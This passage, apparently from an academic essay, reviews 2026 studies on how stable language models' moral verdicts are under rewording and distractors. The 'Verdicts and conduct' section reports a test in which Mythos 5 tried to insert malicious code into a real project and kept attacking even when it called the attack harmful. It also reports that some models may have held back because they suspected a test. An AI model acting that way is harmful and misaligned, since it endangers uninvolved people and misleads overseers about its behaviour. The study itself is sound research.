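Tests on larger collections of cases found smaller effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas, using edits meant to leave the moral conflict intact, and 12.4% of the verdicts changed. Trivial additions and deletions changed about 8%, though some of those verdicts would have changed anyway, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. These changes might not all be errors, because someone who describes their own quarrel has a motive to leave things out, so a reader could reasonably trust the two versions to different degrees.

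*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, reworded a random fifth of its dilemmas twice. Each model's most common answer on a scale of agreement was the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of these dilemmas. Yet each model ranked the dilemmas in almost the same order of acceptability, with correlations of at least 0.87, so the rewording mostly moved answers up or down the scale. If a category has a sharp boundary, small shifts like these matter only for acts near it.

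Irrelevant emotional material can have a larger effect. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that it can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports experiments adding distracting passages to several sets of cases, including some from Delphi's Norm Bank. On cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the verdicts shifted, but the models' answers generally appealed to the same moral foundations as before.

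*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives a possible explanation. In its test, models had to name the morally relevant features of a case, presented either by itself or with distractors, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The lists varied in length and detail, but the models named largely the same features. On Berker's two-step account, current models seem fairly steady in going from facts to reasons and less so in going from reasons to a verdict. However, the studies used different cases, and nobody has yet measured both steps in the same models on the same dilemmas.

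If irrelevant material can shift a verdict by 30%, the shifts of 5 to 15 points that Sauter and Schirmer found are hard to interpret. They acknowledge not including irrelevant changes as a control. Their averages are still informative, because they varied the form of the question and the order of the options, and accidental effects of wording tend to cancel out over many dilemmas. But in any single dilemma, an irrelevant detail might shift a model's verdict more than a relevant one. Irrelevant factors affect people's verdicts too, as the order effects in trolley dilemmas showed.

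Holism is a problem for these tests because it implies that nobody can list the irrelevant details in advance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* includes a change from sunny to rainy weather in its instructions for producing edits, as an example of a morally irrelevant change. That change is usually irrelevant, but not if the dilemma is about someone who left a dog in a parked car. The researchers rightly had people audit the edits, but this means the test relies on human judgment, case by case, about what matters.

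### Verdicts and conduct

A model that gives the right verdict may still act against it. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the episode for a UK AI Security Institute report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, starting when the model was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The more of this information they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause real harm, but it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they called the attack harmful, although the size of this gap between verdict and action depended on how the researchers phrased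 the question. Some models may also have held back from attacking because they suspected that their conduct was being tested.

Particularists hold that moral competence includes seeing what a situation requires while you are in it, without being asked. By that standard, a model's correct answers to a questionnaire are incomplete evidence even of its judgment.

### What a correct reversal is evidence of

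A model that correctly reverses its verdict may have memorized the exception. Liga and colleagues used a pair of phrases, one about lying to save innocent lives and one about lying to save one's public face. Both kinds of lie are so familiar that a model could have learned each verdict separately from its training text. Delphi's test cases came from the same bank as its training cases, so it may have memorized many of the exceptions it got right.

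Rao and colleagues' model produced acceptable circumstances for most of the acts held out of its training, so it cannot have only memorized exceptions. It must have learned something that applies to more than one act, such as that fire spreads through dry material. Learning such an interaction should help with new acts that have the same structure, but not necessarily with unrelated reversals. Libert and colleagues' uneven results fit a collection of separate interactions better than one general skill.

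Someone with the sensitivity that particularists describe would also notice that a consideration matters even if nobody has mentioned it and no earlier case contained it. Most of the tests above cannot detect this ability. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations that rely on ready-made scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. These features also stood out in the cases given to Guarini's network. A better test would hide the decisive fact among many others in a long, ordinary-looking record, and include a matched record without that fact.

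Even success on that test would not settle the dispute with generalists, because any finite set of correct verdicts will fit some set of interactions. A further test is whether a short list of defaults predicts the model's verdicts on reversals that were not used to write the list. If it did, the model's competence would be codifiable, whatever its internal workings. If the list had to keep growing with every new batch of cases, that would favour particularism about the model's judgment, provided the exceptions were reactions to the facts. At present, some would be reactions to the wording, which no list of moral principles should be expected to predict.
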